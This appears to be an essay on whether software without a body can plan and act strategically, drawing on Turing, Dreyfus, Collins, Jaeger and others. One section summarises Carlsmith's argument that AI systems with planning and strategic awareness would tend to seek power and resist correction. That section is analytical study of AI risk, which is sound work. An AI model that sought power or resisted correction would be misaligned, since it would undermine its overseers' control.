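# Can AI systems without bodies act strategically and pursue long-range plans?

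## What it means for software without a body to plan and act strategically

The question of whether a machine needs a body in order to think goes back at least to 1948, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described two ways of building a thinking machine in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. One way was to take a whole human being and replace all the parts with machinery: television cameras, microphones, wheels, "handling servo-mechanisms", and a computer of immense size steering the thing from a distance. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way, although even then the creature would have no contact with food, sex or sport. He also thought it too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" more or less without a body could do, and he named five fields to try it on: games such as chess and bridge, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography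 and mathematics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, says that this list either set or predicted much of the early direction of AI research. (Many early researchers cannot have read it, since the report stayed unpublished until 1970.)

Turing had a doubt about one of the five, learning languages. It would be the most impressive achievement because it is the most human, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. In late 2026, programs play chess and Go at a superhuman level and pass for human in conversation, as Ma and Narayanan (2026) note in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. Language models (neural networks trained to predict text, usually then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks) routinely translate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams,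 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used the model to weaken a digital signature scheme called HAWK.

Present systems therefore rest on the field that worried Turing. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether these systems plan, imagine and strategise. Some hold that such capacities need a physical body, so software can only imitate them. Hubert Dreyfus made the broader claim that intelligence itself needs a body. Others hold that a system needs only a model of its situation, a goal and some way to act, which can include using words, money and contracts.

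### The terms, with an example

Suppose a baker asks a program to win the lease on a corner shop for no more than £3,000 a month. The program can read listings and planning rules, keep notes, and send emails in the baker's name. The landlord has another applicant.

The program is a *disembodied system*, software that runs on physical computers but has no body of its own to sense or move with. It can read a surveyor's remark about damp but cannot go down to the cellar and smell it. Engineers would also call it an *AI agent*, their term for a model that is connected to tools and memory and acts repeatedly towards a goal. Whether it is also an agent in the philosophical sense is a separate question.

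A *world model* is an internal representation that lets the program predict what would follow from an action. The program has one if it can work out that an offer of £2,600 will probably lose to the other applicant, while £2,800 with a five-year term probably will not. *Planning* means choosing present actions by comparing the predicted results of sequences of actions. The program might compare offering £2,800 at once with paying for a survey first and then offering less because of the damp, and pick whichever seems more likely to end in a signed lease. A program that sends every landlord the same opening offer without comparing alternatives is not planning, even if the offer often works.

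*Imagination* is the word most likely to be misunderstood, because many people take it to mean a mental picture. In the functional sense, it means only representing situations that are not present, with or without any inner experience. The program does this when it represents how the landlord might reject an offer that nobody has made yet.

*Strategic action* is acting on a prediction of how others will respond. Working out the order in which to apply for the baker's permits takes planning but no strategy, since the forms won't change in response to what the program does. Keeping quiet about the £3,000 ceiling is strategic if the program does it because it expects the landlord to ask for the full £3,000 on hearing the figure. A *long-range plan* has steps that depend on one another over weeks or longer, and it must survive interruptions and surprises. For example, the baker cannot sign until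 the council approves a flue for the oven, the council takes eight weeks, and in week five the landlord sells the building. To pursue a long-range plan, the program must be able to repair its schedule in week five as well as write a good one in week one.

### What counts as a body

All software runs on hardware, so every computer could be called embodied, but the dispute is about a body in a fuller sense, one that senses, moves and can be harmed. The baker's program runs on chips that draw current and can be switched off. Ma and Narayanan argue that a computer's physical form has no influence on its computations, so an agent's behaviour comes from its internal logic and not from the machine underneath. This argument fits awkwardly with their own definition of embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, which a server has. It seems more useful to ask what the hardware does for the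 program. If an engineer moves the baker's program to a server in another country overnight, its next email to the landlord will be the same. The program doesn't use the server to see or to handle things, and a fire there need not injure it, since a copy can take over.

Whether a system has a body does not depend on where its processor sits. Brooks points out that many laboratory robots have their "brains" off board, in racks of computers or in the cloud, much as Turing proposed. Those robots still have bodies, because the distant processor takes input from cameras and sends output to wheels and arms. Ma and Narayanan define an agent by a similar loop of continuously sensing an environment and acting on it, but they allow the loop to run entirely through data. The baker's program runs such a loop when it sends an email, reads the reply and writes the next email based on it.

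### Carlsmith's three properties

Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI have a lot riding on this. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concentrates on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
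- Agentic planning. The system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Those models are broad and informed enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment would bring about.

Carlsmith's standard example of planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system counts as planning, whatever algorithm it runs, if it comes close enough to choosing actions by their modelled results that one could predict its behaviour on that basis. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets this test, while thermostats and forest fires fail it. A text predictor that continues the words "the following is an excellent business plan" with an excellent business plan also fails, unless it produces the text to further some objective.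 AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, however, because it models only the Go board. A strategically aware system could answer, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use the model behind those answers to make its plans.

None of the three definitions mentions a body. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a planner has any particular opportunities for action, counts systems that can only answer questions as possible planners, and adds that planning is useful for more than just systems with robot bodies. But this doesn't show that software without a body can meet the definitions. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus could accept all three and reply that only a creature with a body ever acquires a good enough model of the world to meet them.

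The risk argument depends on planning and strategic awareness because together they give a system reason to seek power. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. A system that plans, and whose model of the world covers power, will tend to find that more power serves its objective, more or less whatever that objective is. If the objective differs from what the designers intended, the system also has a reason to resist correction, and advanced capability makes that resistance dangerous. Without planning and strategic awareness, the harm looks more like an industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread, and Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain such passive harm before it became an existential catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance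 of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

If planning or strategic awareness required a body, this argument would not apply to software in a data centre, however good its output. But the fact that all familiar planners have bodies is not enough to show that planning requires one. Carlsmith observes that claims of the form "humans do this task using that capability, so AI systems will need it too" have a poor track record. Carlsmith means this as a warning against assuming that future AI must plan at all, but it applies equally well to inferring that planning requires a body because humans have bodies.

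### The symbol grounding problem

A better defence comes from the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the link between symbols and the things they stand for. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry explains unknown marks with other unknown marks, so the learner never connects any of them to things in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that a computer which handles symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read its output. He proposes a system that would form internal copies of what its senses receive, learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to the detector for those features. It could then combine grounded words to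 define new ones, just as someone who has never seen a zebra can learn that it is a horse with stripes.

On this account, "damp" is to the baker's program only a word that turns up near "cellar" and "repairs". Researchers disagree about whether words can get their meaning only through the senses. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get round the problem without solving it, because they work from text by people whose words already had meaning, so whatever grounding they have is borrowed. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, maintains that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, though he is surprised by how much it can do without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five things called grounding and argue that the one at issue, reference to things in the world, depends on the right causal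 history. In their view, training on human judgements of a model's answers can supply that history, and a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In experiments, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, traced how models connect words to information about the surroundings and located the connection in the network's middle layers. The mechanism they found is real, but it links two kinds of input, which is less than Harnad asked for.

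The most useful discussion for strategy is the philosopher David Chalmers's *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). Chalmers imagines a being that takes in and produces language but has no other senses. It could not fully grasp "red", but it could do arithmetic, reason about causes, and think about Barack Obama, because the name reaches it through a community of speakers with a causal connection to him. The argument depends on our being able to conceive of such a being, and Chalmers concedes that science might yet discover some hidden essence of thought that ties it to sensing. He also doesn't claim that language models think, only that a lack of senses would not stop them. If Chalmers is right, the baker's program may have a thin grasp of "damp", and can still make mistakes about the cellar, but it may have a perfectly good grasp of "rent", "deadline" and "rival offer", which are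 the kind of words that matter most in a lease negotiation.

### Possession, attribution and influence

Much of the argument about AI systems without bodies conflates three questions: whether such a system can plan and act strategically at all, when it is right to say that a particular system can, and how far the system can affect the world. A positive answer to one of these questions does not imply a positive answer to another.

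AlphaGo plans, and its plans affect only a Go board. Without its email account, the baker's program could still compare offers, but the lease would go to someone else. A program can also have influence without planning. A ten-line script that outbids every rival by £50 might win the shop and put the other applicant out of business without comparing courses of action.

A program's behaviour can be a poor guide to whether it plans strategically. If the program weighs the landlord's likely replies, but the landlord has seen only one polite email that a template could have produced, the landlord has no good grounds for calling it a strategist, even though it is one. A different program might copy out, message by message, the emails from an old negotiation that happened to run the same way, and the landlord could reasonably but mistakenly credit it with foresight. Carlsmith notes that it need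 not be easy to tell whether a system is planning. People also disagree about what should count as evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes an "intentional stance", predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, whereas others want to inspect the mechanism. It can also be unclear which system the plan belongs to. Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive that pursues the company's earnings as a whole, although none of its component programs does so alone. Separate programs generate plans, predict their effect on earnings, predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and split them into tasks.

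Agents often influence the world through other people. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language-model agent whose goal is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It looks for work it can sell online, such as code fixes and data processing, tracks which methods pay best, and expands those. A cooperative human transfers the money, handles identity checks and gets past websites' defences against bots, but contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan conclude that the task needs no body. Because this is a thought experiment that treats computing as practically free, it helps show what is possible but provides little evidence of what present agents earn. If the human stops answering messages, the agent can no longer collect its pay, even though its abilities are unchanged. The baker's program will similarly depend on somebody to pick up the keys.

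## Madeleine: how much body does understanding need?

Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that intelligence needs a body in a 1967 article, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", and expanded it in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers reacted badly. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT ridiculed the claim that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. The argument that lasted concerns how anyone works out what matters in a situation, and has little to do with speed. A planner has to work out what matters before it can compare any plans.

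### Why rules run out

AI programs of the 1960s applied explicit rules to explicit data. The sociologist Harry Collins, who argued with Dreyfus for some 25 years, repeats one of Dreyfus's examples about such programs in *The New Orthodoxy* (2008). To behave sensibly about wine, a program needs one rule for bringing a bottle to a dinner party and another for buying a bottle at a restaurant. To choose between them, it needs a further rule for identifying the occasion, and then another for when that rule applies. Collins, following Wittgenstein, calls this the rules regress. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of teaching notes, gives a version with plants. A rule for recognising plants will mention leaves and bark, so the program needs rules for recognising those, and so on down to something it can recognise without a rule. But if it can recognise anything without a rule, it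 is unclear why it needed one for plants.

Dreyfus thinks people escape the regress because they take in a situation as a whole before they pick out its parts. He describes someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither. Once the drinker thinks of "milk", they can recognize its other qualities, including whether it is sour. They don't work through a list of liquids or try "gasoline", because they are at a meal and already expect certain things there. A computer has no such background. It must take up each piece of information explicitly or not at all, so it has to build the whole from the details.

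Dreyfus then ties this sense of the whole to the body, particularly to our ability to move and handle things. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) illustrates this with someone learning to drive. A beginner follows a rule, such as changing into second gear when the needle reaches ten miles an hour. Later the driver goes by the sound of the engine, which words can't adequately describe. An expert coming off a motorway too fast slows down correctly without calculating anything. On this account, the skill is a readiness to respond to situations rather than a stored list of rules. Dreyfus suspected that detached, logical thinking depends on this kind of coping and is guided by it. If so, the baker's program could hold every listing and planning rule in the city and still have no sense of which ones mattered to this lease.

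The step from rules to bodies is the weak one. The regress shows that explicit rules must end somewhere, but it doesn't show that whatever takes over must be bodily. One of Dreyfus's own examples is chess, which makes few demands on the body. He cites an estimate that a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. He also thought that a rule-driven computer would still fail if it had wheels and arms. But he saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. He was criticizing digital computers that run explicit rules, and he thought the missing body explained what was wrong with them.

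One of Dreyfus's examples has since become a test of the diagnosis. In 1972 he wrote that no one knew how to begin making a versatile machine that would type out what people said to it, because listeners hear the same sound waves differently depending on the meaning they expect. Phones now take dictation with software that has a microphone but nothing else resembling a body.

### The woman in the wheelchair

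Oliver Sacks described Madeleine in his 1985 book *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair, and could not do simple things to look after herself. She had little of the practical experience that Dreyfus thought understanding grew from. Yet she was well informed and fully fluent. *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020) attributes this to long conversations with the people who cared for her.

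The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used Madeleine's case to argue against Dreyfus. He argued that if she could learn to understand the world mostly by talking about it, then bodily skill was not what made understanding possible, and a computer might learn the same way. Lenat could point to the Turing test as his sign of success. In that test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

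According to Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body, with an inside and an outside, and that she could move and responded emotionally to other people. Unlike a computer, she could make sense of the world through what she felt. He therefore predicted that until machines had bodies much like ours, they would be unable to grasp the point of view from which people perceive, act and judge, and so would not pass the Turing test.

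It is reasonable to say this about Madeleine, who certainly felt hunger and could tell up from down, but it changes the theory. In 1972 Dreyfus had argued that the body mattered because of its skilled dealings with objects, and Madeleine had very few of those. If a body that merely feels is enough, practical skill can't be what stops the regress, and Dreyfus needed a new account of how feeling stops it. Guo reports a similar complaint from Collins, who thought that Dreyfus treated the body as a physical thing in ordinary cases and as something closer to a concept when discussing Madeleine.

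### Whose body shapes a language

Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but did not share his optimism about computers. He thought Dreyfus had confused the body of a species with the body of one of its members, and he stated a separate thesis about each.

Collins's *social embodiment thesis* is that the bodies typical of a species shape its way of life and therefore its language. People have a word for chairs because of how their knees bend, and lions, if they talked, would have no use for one. Dreyfus could agree with this, but he and Collins disagreed over the *minimal embodiment thesis*, which is that an individual can share in nearly all of that way of life with only as much body as it takes to join the conversation. Collins suggests this might mean a brain, a larynx and ears, or equivalents, but does not settle on a list. He compares the individual to a rabbit that has lost two legs.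 It will not live long, but if it mates first, its young will have four legs because the injury is not inherited. Similarly, he argues, damage to a speaker's body need not affect the language that the speaker learns and uses. A woman who has never sat on a chair of her own accord can learn what chairs are from people who have.

Such a person acquires what Collins calls *interactional expertise*, which is enough fluency in the language of an activity to make sound practical judgements about it without being able to do it. Collins argues that large organisations could not run without this expertise. In gravitational-wave physics, the field that detects faint ripples in space, each specialist does one or two jobs and knows the others only through talk. The manager of a detector project must decide how colleagues should do work that he never does himself. Dreyfus rejected the idea, which Collins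 says led him to claim that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

### The imitation games

Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with a version of the Turing test in which every participant is human. A judge who belongs to some group questions two hidden players, one who also belongs to the group and one who pretends to. If interactional expertise is real, a pretender who has spent long enough among the group's members should be able to pass, even if they have done little or none of the group's activity.

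In one series colour-blind people posed as people who see colours normally, and the judges could not tell them apart. In another test the pretender was Collins himself, who had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without practising any physics. According to *Faking versus making*, physicists wrote about half a dozen questions and emailed them to Collins and to a real physicist, who both had to answer without looking anything up. Other physicists then compared the answers, knowing that only one set came from a colleague. Collins passed, and in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) he counts two such successes.

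A later series with blind players is more informative because it included a comparison. People who had lost their sight in early childhood posed as sighted, and Collins reports that sighted judges found it very hard to pick them out. The judges could ask, for instance, roughly how far over the line a tennis ball must land before the umpire can be sure it is out. Sighted people who posed as blind before blind judges did far worse. Lenient judges or easy questions would have helped both groups. Collins's explanation is that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people talk.

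### Selinger's objections and the revisions of 2020

Everyone who played these games had a body and had already grown up with a language. The philosopher Evan Selinger argued that Madeleine was less disembodied than a computer, because she could feel the pull of gravity, tell front from back, sense movement and form bonds with other people. He also suggested that anyone with a body can extrapolate from activities they know to ones they don't. Collins replied that if extrapolation had no limits, anyone who could do one activity would understand them all, and there would be no specialists. His reply rules out unlimited extrapolation, but not the more modest claim that people need some early experience of touch and movement before they can learn the rest through talk.

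In 2007 Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins published a joint paper that, as Guo recounts, described what a proper test of minimal embodiment would require. Experimenters would have to keep a child unconscious from birth in a machine that blocked all sensation beyond the minimum the theory allows, talk to the child, and see whether it became a competent speaker. That experiment would be unethical. Without it, the games show that a person who already has a language and concepts can learn another subject by talking, but not how the person acquired that language and those concepts.

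By 2020 Collins had changed his mind about part of the case. Imagining alien visitors whose language humans might never learn had made him reconsider cats and dogs. Pets grow up hearing people talk every day, and their senses of touch, balance and movement are much like ours, yet none of them learns to speak. Chimpanzees have done only slightly better. He concluded that these animals lack the right kind of brain, and that the human brain evolved together with human bodies and speech. Because Madeleine had a human brain and computers don't, her case could not settle the matter for computers, and Collins called his earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty".

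He now distinguished three senses of "body". He still thought that the individual body mattered little and that Dreyfus was wrong to insist on it. The species body mattered because it gave rise to the human brain, but if engineers could build an equivalent brain some other way, it would need only immersion in conversation to understand. The third was the "generalised body", the basic senses that humans share with animals. Collins could not say whether a thinker needs one. He complained, with some justice, that nobody who thought it necessary had said how many senses a thinker could lose before understanding failed.

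### A learner with nothing but text

Training a language model comes surprisingly close to the experiment that nobody could run on a child. In the simplest case, the learner has no senses and no family, and gets only words. The comparison is loose, since the model doesn't start with a human brain and reads far more than any child hears. Both men had made predictions about the outcome. Dreyfus expected machines to fail the Turing test until they had bodies like ours. Collins, in his 2008 *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, wrote that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test without being embedded in "lived social life", and that nobody had any idea how to do that.

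Ma and Narayanan note that programs now pass for human in conversation. Collins can partly defend his view by pointing to the phrase "well-designed", because his own judges are insiders trying to catch an impostor, which is a harder test than a chat with a stranger. Dreyfus's prediction is more difficult to defend, because ordinary conversation constantly draws on the human point of view that he thought a machine without a feeling body could not grasp.

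In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus challenged the optimists to show how the human context of our thinking "can either be ignored or programmed". Language models do neither, and they avoid the rules regress because nobody writes them a rule for what is relevant at a dinner party. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network until its predictions improve, and whatever sense of relevance the model has comes from that. In 2002 Dreyfus thought neural networks were a good model of how experience can shape a response without any store of separate memories, but he worried about how they generalise. Everything resembles everything else in countless ways, and he argued that a network that picks up on different resemblances from the ones people notice will not learn our skills or find its way about in our world.

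Collins's 2024 paper suggests an answer, although he does not offer it as one. A network that learns English from text finds patterns that people put there, which Collins calls implicit supervision. If writers sort the world as creatures with hands and knees would, a network trained on their writing can learn to sort it the same way. That would explain how a system with no body can make roughly human judgements of relevance. This explanation is an inference, not an experimental result, but it fits the facts better than the idea that each learner needs its own body. Human bodies would still have been necessary to produce the language.

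This evidence favors the social embodiment thesis and suggests that the minimal thesis was too cautious about fluency, since the models are fluent without a larynx or a human-type brain. The argument from pets is also somewhat weaker, because cats have senses, bodies and a home among people but do not talk, while models have none of these and talk very well. Guo reads the models as large-scale confirmation of interactional expertise, though she thinks their ability proves hollow when a task requires physical interaction.

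### What people have not written down

Collins grants that the models come closer to being socialised than any earlier AI, but he has not conceded that they understand as people do. He thinks they lack the first stage of socialisation, which for a child takes place at home. A parent calls the same rattle "rattle" every time, and Collins speculates that a child gets its first idea of truth from this consistency. A language model, "born into a body of text", starts at a much later stage, with the internet, where every opinion can be found. As evidence, he asked ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books, but one did not seem to exist, and two were other authors' books with altered titles. A referee who tried a later version did not get these errors. Collins replied that an extra check against lists of published books could have removed the errors without removing their cause. That is possible,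 but the link between how parents talk to a child and truthfulness remains a guess.

His work on laboratories gives him a better argument. In the early 1970s he studied physicists trying to build a new type of laser, a case Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy component, the capacitor, on the bench, and the laser would not fire. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, but at first a builder could do it without knowing why it worked. The explanation appeared in print later. In those early days, a system that learned only from documents would have failed, as did the physicists who relied on them.

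Much expert judgement is like this, at least for a while. When Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked their whole method, they decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author and partly because they had a feel for how cranks write. They had learned most of this from conversations within a small community, which language models have no access to. Collins and Thorne accept that models which handle speech could one day be included in them.

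Collins and Thorne also tried to trick the models with a version of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse. In the usual problem, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. Collins and Thorne changed only the setting. In April 2025 they gave their version to 20 language models, and all 20 advised swapping. They also put it to people, after explaining the usual puzzle and its solution, and got 14 replies. They discarded two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat, and so should not swap.

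The exclusions matter, because a person who answers "yes" without explanation may well have missed the point about goats. But even if all four had missed it, the score would be ten out of 14 people against none out of 20 models. That difference is real, though the test was small and the models are now well over a year old. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made a similar mistake when the writer Nikhil Anand told it that someone had put a dead cat in the box in Schrödinger's thought experiment. It gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive. In both cases the models seem to have followed a familiar text and overlooked the details that had been changed.

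Collins and Thorne go further, holding that models improve on such puzzles only because people discuss the answers in print or developers insert them, and that the models fail on any new question. An example in their own paper poses a difficulty for this view. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on a version with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. It later got it right, perhaps because people had written about it. Collins then made up another version, with solid doors, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and they admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Later results also count against the general claim. No existing text contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, as Williams reports, Alpöge found with Claude, or the weakness in HAWK that Anthropic's researchers found with it.

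They make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the methods and progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics may be an example. This exception leaves a narrower and more believable claim about matters that people settle by judgement and conversation. *More problems of large language models*, a follow-up published in June 2026, sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information.

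Strategy involves a good deal of this. Suppose the baker's landlord lives above the shop and cares more about having a quiet tenant than about another £200 a month. Most writing about leases concerns money, so the program may keep raising its offer, much as the 20 models kept choosing the car. If the landlord or a neighbour mentions the noise in an email, the program can take it into account. If everyone in the street knows about it but nobody has written it down, the program will plan badly, and so would a human agent working by email from another city. A body would help here mainly by letting the planner visit the street and learn what the neighbours know.

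Other gaps may be permanent but do little harm to a plan. Collins doubts that any amount of talk can let someone imagine what it is like to give birth or be tortured. A planner needs to know what people in pain will do and agree to, and much has been written about that. The accuracy of the program's predictions is what matters to someone negotiating against it. Whether the program really understands is a separate question, which Collins sidesteps by counting as understanding anything that passes a hard enough imitation game.

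Madeleine's case makes it plausible that a planner can learn most of what it needs to know through words. It doesn't show where a program's goals might come from, because Madeleine had a living body and presumably got hungry, bored and lonely like anyone else. It also shows little about the power to act, because she could ask for things but somebody else had to fetch them.

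## The bacterium and the program: do goals require a living body?

A bacterium swims towards where there is more food, though nobody gave it that task. Johannes Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) starts its case against artificial agents from this fact. Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology at the University of Vienna, holds that the bacterium acts on its own behalf, while a program always acts on behalf of someone else. The baker's program, for example, looks for a lease because the baker asked for one. Dreyfus thought that skill required a body, but Jaeger's argument is about goals and would apply however skilled the program was.

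Jaeger says the bacterium has a "model" of its surroundings only in a very thin sense, in that evolution has left it with a mechanism that responds to nutrients in a way that usually leads to more of them. He doesn't claim that it thinks or intends anything. Its main goal is to stay alive, and swimming serves that goal. A program's goal comes from a programmer, a designer or a data scientist. People chose the language model's task of completing phrases, and in Jaeger's view that makes the goal theirs. He thinks this is easy to miss because language models learn from huge amounts of text with little explicit instruction.

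### How a cell makes itself

Jaeger traces the bacterium's goal to *autopoiesis*, which means that a living thing makes and maintains its own parts. In a cell, this takes three processes that depend on one another. The cell's metabolism builds proteins, fats and the components of DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The cell maintains that chemistry by moving nutrients, salts and waste across its membrane, and its metabolism builds both the membrane and the transport proteins. A candle flame also sustains itself by using up energy, but it is not autopoietic because it does not make its own wick.

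This loop gives the cell a standard of success that no designer had to supply. Some changes keep the loop running and others stop it, which kills the cell. A program has nothing comparable. As Jaeger points out, people can store, erase and reload it repeatedly without affecting its performance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a precarious system to keep itself viable, and distinguishes this from both a target assigned by a designer and conscious intention. However, the paper holds that self-maintenance is not enough for agency in a strong sense, which also requires adjusting to events that have not happened yet. The baker's program does at least something like this when it prepares for a rejection.

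Jaeger accepts that software can simulate autopoiesis. The mathematician John von Neumann showed decades ago that patterns on a grid, updated by fixed rules, can reproduce themselves. But Jaeger expects any such simulation to leave out some of what a living system can do, partly because of mathematical arguments from the theorist Robert Rosen and partly because a simulated cell would still be software running on someone else's machine.

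### Hardware, software and the size of the world

The second of Jaeger's three differences between organisms and algorithms is that a cell's code and machinery can be distinguished in theory but cannot exist without each other. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run any program. In a cell, the genes carry the code for enzymes, and the enzymes read and copy the genes. The code gives the order of the building blocks in a protein, but how the chain folds depends on physics and on the state of the whole cell. Jaeger therefore thinks that putting a program into a robot would not make it an agent. People would still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the code.

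The third difference is between small and large worlds, terms Jaeger borrows from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a defined starting point, a defined target and a finite set of possible steps between them. Jaeger places all algorithms in small worlds, however vast those worlds may be. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. An algorithm can't do this for them, he argues, because it would need to know what is relevant before it could limit its search, and finding that out would take another search. This regress resembles the one Dreyfus found in rules. Jaeger thinks organisms escape it because evolution has equipped them to tell food from poison, and because things matter to them since they can die.

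He lists seven features as the minimum for general intelligence. He grants algorithms three of them, reasoning, problem solving and learning, but denies them the other four: common sense and the abilities to set and adjust their own goals, deal with ambiguous situations, and find new ways of representing what they know. He puts the probability that a language model will ever achieve real agency at "almost infinitesimally small", and expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

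He accepts that software can plan, and lists chess and Go, complicated scheduling and planning, and long mathematical proofs among the tasks at which algorithms beat people. But he objects that the plan is never really the program's own.

### Survival as one hard goal

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not need a body. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They ask whether each of these properties needs a body or only grounding.

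They argue that prediction needs neither, since language models became very good at predicting text from the statistics of text alone. Motivation does need grounding, because a system that only predicts has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Something outside the system has to mark a signed lease as good and a rent of £3,200 as bad. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes. If landlords ignore emails the baker's program sends on Friday evenings, it could send some on Tuesday to test whether timing is the reason. This requires surroundings that respond consistently, but an inbox can provide them. Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes, which is the same problem as motivation, and a way to move towards better ones. For the latter, they point to decades of reinforcement learning, which trains programs through trial, error and reward and has produced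 superhuman players of chess and Go.

Autopoiesis seems to pose a serious objection to the idea that an agent can have goals without a living body. Every intelligent agent we know of is alive, and some theorists see thinking as an extension of the body's work of keeping itself stable. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a world that keeps changing. They argue that life produced intelligence because staying alive is hard, and that a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could do the same.

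This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only survival could call for intelligence. It is less convincing as an answer to Jaeger, who denies that survival is a goal like the others. If the baker's program fails, the baker has no shop but the program is unchanged, whereas a bacterium that fails to survive no longer exists. Ma and Narayanan don't explain how a goal could matter to a program in that way, and they don't think it has to. They write that an "uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. They treat the ability to create new goals as a feature of human beings, whereas Jaeger considers it necessary for general intelligence.

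Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Ma and Narayanan drew their four properties from five published definitions of intelligence, none of which requires an agent to choose its own purposes, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. Jaeger's list leads almost as easily to the opposite conclusion. The baker's landlord can't learn what to expect from either definition.

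A more serious problem for the reply is where values come from. Ma and Narayanan say they come from feedback outside the agent, such as when people judge a model's answers during training. But the people who give the feedback have bodies, and much of what they value depends on being able to go hungry or get hurt. Bodies may therefore be necessary for any values to exist, even if a particular agent can do without one. Collins argued similarly that human bodies shaped the words of our language, which a learner without a body could then pick up.

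Jaeger has a similar problem with the bacterium, whose attraction to nutrients also comes from outside it. Natural selection fixed that attraction long before this bacterium existed, and the bacterium can't reconsider whether to stay alive. When Jaeger writes that organisms "set" their own goals, he conflates having goals that no designer assigned with being able to choose or revise them. No designer assigned the bacterium's goals, but it can't choose them any more than the baker's program can choose its own.

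### Internal embodiment

Some researchers accept that a thinker doesn't have to be alive but still require something found in living bodies. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, such as moving around and handling objects, from *internal embodiment*, which they define as the lasting representation of an agent's own internal state. In animals, this includes sensing hunger and keeping temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. They argue that AI research has concentrated on robots and neglected internal embodiment. The paper, by researchers at the University of Southern California, UCLA and Google DeepMind, was published in *Neuron* in April 2026.

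Their main evidence is a test of perception. A point-light figure shows a person as about a dozen dots on the joints, and people recognise it immediately. Google's Gemini 2.0 mistook one for a constellation. Newer models did much better with an upright figure, but when the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees, all the models they tried in October 2025 failed, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

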